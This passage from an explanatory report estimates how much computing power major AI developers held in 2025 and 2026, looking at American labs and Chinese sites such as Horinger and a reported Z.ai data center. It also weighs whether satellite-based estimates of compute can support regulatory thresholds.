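| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 1.6 | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 1.4 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 1.6 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
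| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.1 | SpaceX's filing and satellite images |

The intervals for the first four all overlap one another. SpaceXAI's overlaps only Meta's. The documentation gives a slightly higher estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000 with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, but using it doesn't change which intervals overlap.

Even when the intervals for two developers overlap, one fleet can be much more likely to be the larger. The middle column below gives the chance that one fleet was larger than the other, assuming the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the log scale. The last column also accounts for uncertainty about each developer's MFU and goodput, and gives the chance that the first developer could train the larger model if both trained for the same time on the same share of their chips.

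| Comparison | Chance that the first had more computing | Chance that it could train the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 62% | 56% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 92% | 72% |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 79% | 66% |
| Anthropic and Meta | 68% | 60% |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | 94% | 77% |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | Over 99% | 85% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are about equally likely to be ahead of each other. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", which is stronger than the 92% suggests. That wording may be justified if the two estimates share errors that cancel in the comparison. But Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW and OpenAI at 1.9 GW. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and Epoch AI allows for this by giving Anthropic a wide range of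 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Even the last column may rank developers wrongly, because it assumes that each one gives the same share of its chips to its largest run. A developer with half as many chips as a rival could match the rival's largest run by using 80% of its chips while the rival uses 40%. The legal thresholds don't help with the ranking either, because even the lowest figure in the first table, 551,000 H100e for Meta's nearest rival, SpaceXAI, is almost ten times what a 90-day run of 1e26 FLOP needs.

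#### Growth in 2026

The end-2025 ranking was out of date within months. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. It also cites third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If those forecasts are right, power alone is no longer enough to rank the two companies.

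Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e by renting Colossus 1, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, grew by another 200,000 in the first half of 2026. Not counting Anthropic's other new contracts, those two additions would bring it to about 1.67 million H100e, close to OpenAI's total six months earlier.

SpaceXAI gained compute by building the Colossus sites and lost some by renting it out. The sites reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, and Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million of that remained for SpaceXAI after it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Google's contract for 110,000 GPUs from October would take about 280,000 H100e more, leaving SpaceXAI at most 0.8 million until Colossus 2 expands. The Colossus 1 rental alone changed the difference between Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's compute by more than 550,000 H100e, because Anthropic gained what SpaceXAI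 lost, but satellite images would not have shown the change.

Meta has also been building quickly. Epoch AI projected from its site data that Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, would reach 1.0 million H100e in October 2026. That would equal the median estimate of all the computing capacity Meta's AI lab used ten months earlier, but the lab has to share Meta's chips with advertising and content recommendation.

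### Chinese developers

Outsiders have less evidence about both power and chips for Chinese developers. Huawei's Horinger campus is relatively well documented, and its estimated training compute is very close to the California threshold. At the middle values, 90% of its 81,000 H100e could do 1.4e26 FLOP in 90 days. Combining Epoch AI's interval for the campus with the uncertainty about MFU and goodput gives a range of about 5e25 to 4e26 FLOP.

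Those middle values come from Nvidia systems, so they may be too high for Huawei's chips. Scaling up Cunningham's estimate for LongCat 2.0, which Meituan trained on Chinese chips, gives 1.0e26 FLOP instead, exactly at the threshold. That estimate depends on assumed utilisation, so it is no more certain than the first one.

The date of the run also matters. According to Epoch AI, Horinger had only about 19,000 H100e until May 2026 and 41,000 until August, enough for 3.3e25 and 7.2e25 FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day run on the full 81,000 could not have ended before mid-November. Matching Grok 4's compute would take the full campus more than ten months.

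It is also unclear how much of Horinger a single developer could use. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of users, although Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

#### The reported Z.ai site

The Chinese developer Z.ai is a harder case. On 20 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company had finished a 1 GW data center containing only Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, the report cited one person familiar with the matter, who said that part of the site was running and that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. The person didn't disclose the site's location, cost, construction timeline or chip supplier.

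Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, also cites people familiar with the matter and adds that Z.ai will use the site to deploy its GLM models as well as train them. Z.ai did not immediately comment. Without knowing the site's location, outsiders can't check its cooling equipment or count its finished buildings.

The table shows how much the results depend on what the gigawatt measures. Here, 1 GW is facility power with a peak PUE of 1.24, and the figures for power and computing per chip for the Chinese hardware come from Horinger.

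| Assumption | Chips | H100e | 90-day run on 90% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full of GB200s, for comparison | 378,000 | 955,000 | 1.7e27 FLOP |
| Full of Chinese chips | 534,000 | 384,000 | 6.7e26 FLOP |
| One-tenth full of Chinese chips | 53,000 | 38,000 | 6.7e25 FLOP |
| One cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips | 10,000 | 7,200 | 1.3e25 FLOP |

If the site were full, Z.ai could train a model with more compute than Grok 4. If it were one-tenth full, the company would probably not reach the California threshold in 90 days. A single 10,000-chip cluster would slightly exceed the EU threshold. The estimates for Chinese hardware differ by a factor of about 50, far more than the usual error for a 1 GW site.

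Limited chip supply makes a full site in July 2026 very unlikely. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei, the likeliest supplier, shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025. Filling the site would take two-thirds of that number, almost five times as many chips as Huawei has at Horinger. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total production of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware also concludes that China can put up a gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

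This argument is weaker if Z.ai buys from several suppliers. Chang reports that Z.ai also acquired XCore Sigma, whose software helps developers use AI chips from different vendors, so a mixed fleet is possible. With other vendors' chips, Z.ai could fill more of the site, though probably not all of it.

An estimate for one Chinese site can also miss much of the computing power its developer uses. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and those chips may be in other buildings or other countries. National totals don't help much. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW, but that covers data centers in general, and Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi don't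 treat it as a measure of AI computing.

### The dispute over using these estimates for oversight

Supporters of satellite monitoring want regulators to have evidence that doesn't come from the companies they regulate. The Federation of American Scientists report on satellite imagery proposes using the imagery as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements, after finding that official timelines and permits didn't match the construction visible at the sites it studied. The images are fairly cheap, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

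Such evidence can limit a disputed claim, as it did with the OpenAI memo about Anthropic. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. If its fleet had also been 42% the size of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e. But Epoch AI estimates from its data center work that two Amazon campuses already gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000, and the company rented many Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs elsewhere. The estimate based on spending was therefore probably too low, and the memo's higher figure was plausible. The campuses set only a lower limit on Anthropic's computing, so they couldn't show whether the memo's figure was too low.

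The report also describes doubts from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. The report accepts that images can't show chips, but defends using them to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. A broad estimate is enough to judge a gigawatt campus against a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, but not to judge Horinger.

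#### Small sites

A developer doesn't need a large campus to pass a fixed threshold. The report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings and lack clear visual features. A 90-day training run at the California threshold needs about 60 MW, near the lower end of that range, while one at the EU threshold needs only about 6 MW. A regulator relying on satellite images would miss many of the sites that could pass the EU threshold.

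The problem gets smaller as runs get larger. A run of 4e27 FLOP would take nearly fifty sites of 50 MW each and about 900,000 GB200s, even if the sites lost no speed by working together. The developer could spread out the buildings, but it would still have to buy or rent the chips, and an order that large would be hard to hide from suppliers. This doesn't help with a developer that stays just above 1e25 FLOP.

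#### Rented chips

The owner of a site may not be the one training there, as at Colossus 1. This is a serious problem for an outsider who has only images and permits, but a regulator with legal powers could ask the cloud company who rents the chips.

Renting also doesn't necessarily make a developer's total harder to estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing, yet Epoch AI's intervals for them are narrower than those for the AI labs of Google and Meta, whose parent companies own huge fleets. Contracts and cloud bills leave traces in filings and press reports, whereas a company can move chips between its own divisions without disclosing it. For Google and Meta, a regulator would need internal records even if it knew every site they owned.

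#### Better algorithms

The most fundamental objection is that a model's capability depends on more than computing power. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a developer that needed 60 MW to train a model would need 15 MW to match it two years later. A threshold fixed in FLOP would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

Chinese developers offer some evidence for this objection. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese labs as having reorganised around scarce computing power, which has taken up engineering time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, describes the model as challenging the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days after the release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers to save computing power for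 existing ones. Moonshot had therefore trained a model that competed with the leading ones even though it had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay.

Epoch AI's ranking of American developers by computing at the end of 2025 also differed from its ranking of them in the business market. There, it agrees with an outside estimate that Anthropic led, followed by OpenAI and then Google. Sales depend on more than model quality, but the difference is another reason not to treat a ranking by H100e as a ranking by capability.

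Supporters can reply that better methods also help the developers with the most chips. If everyone can use the same improvement, a developer with ten times its rival's compute can still train a larger model. Regulators could lower a fixed threshold as methods improve, or follow Erben and colleagues' recommendation to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Regulators would have to test the models to follow that recommendation, because a developer may keep its best methods secret, and an estimate based on power would not reveal them.

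How much these objections matter depends on what a regulator does with the estimate. An outsider who estimates that a site draws 100 MW can be 84% confident that it could complete a run of 1e26 FLOP in 90 days. That is enough to justify asking the operator who uses the chips and for what. It would be poor grounds for a penalty, because about one such site in six could not complete the run, and the operators of many others may never have attempted one.
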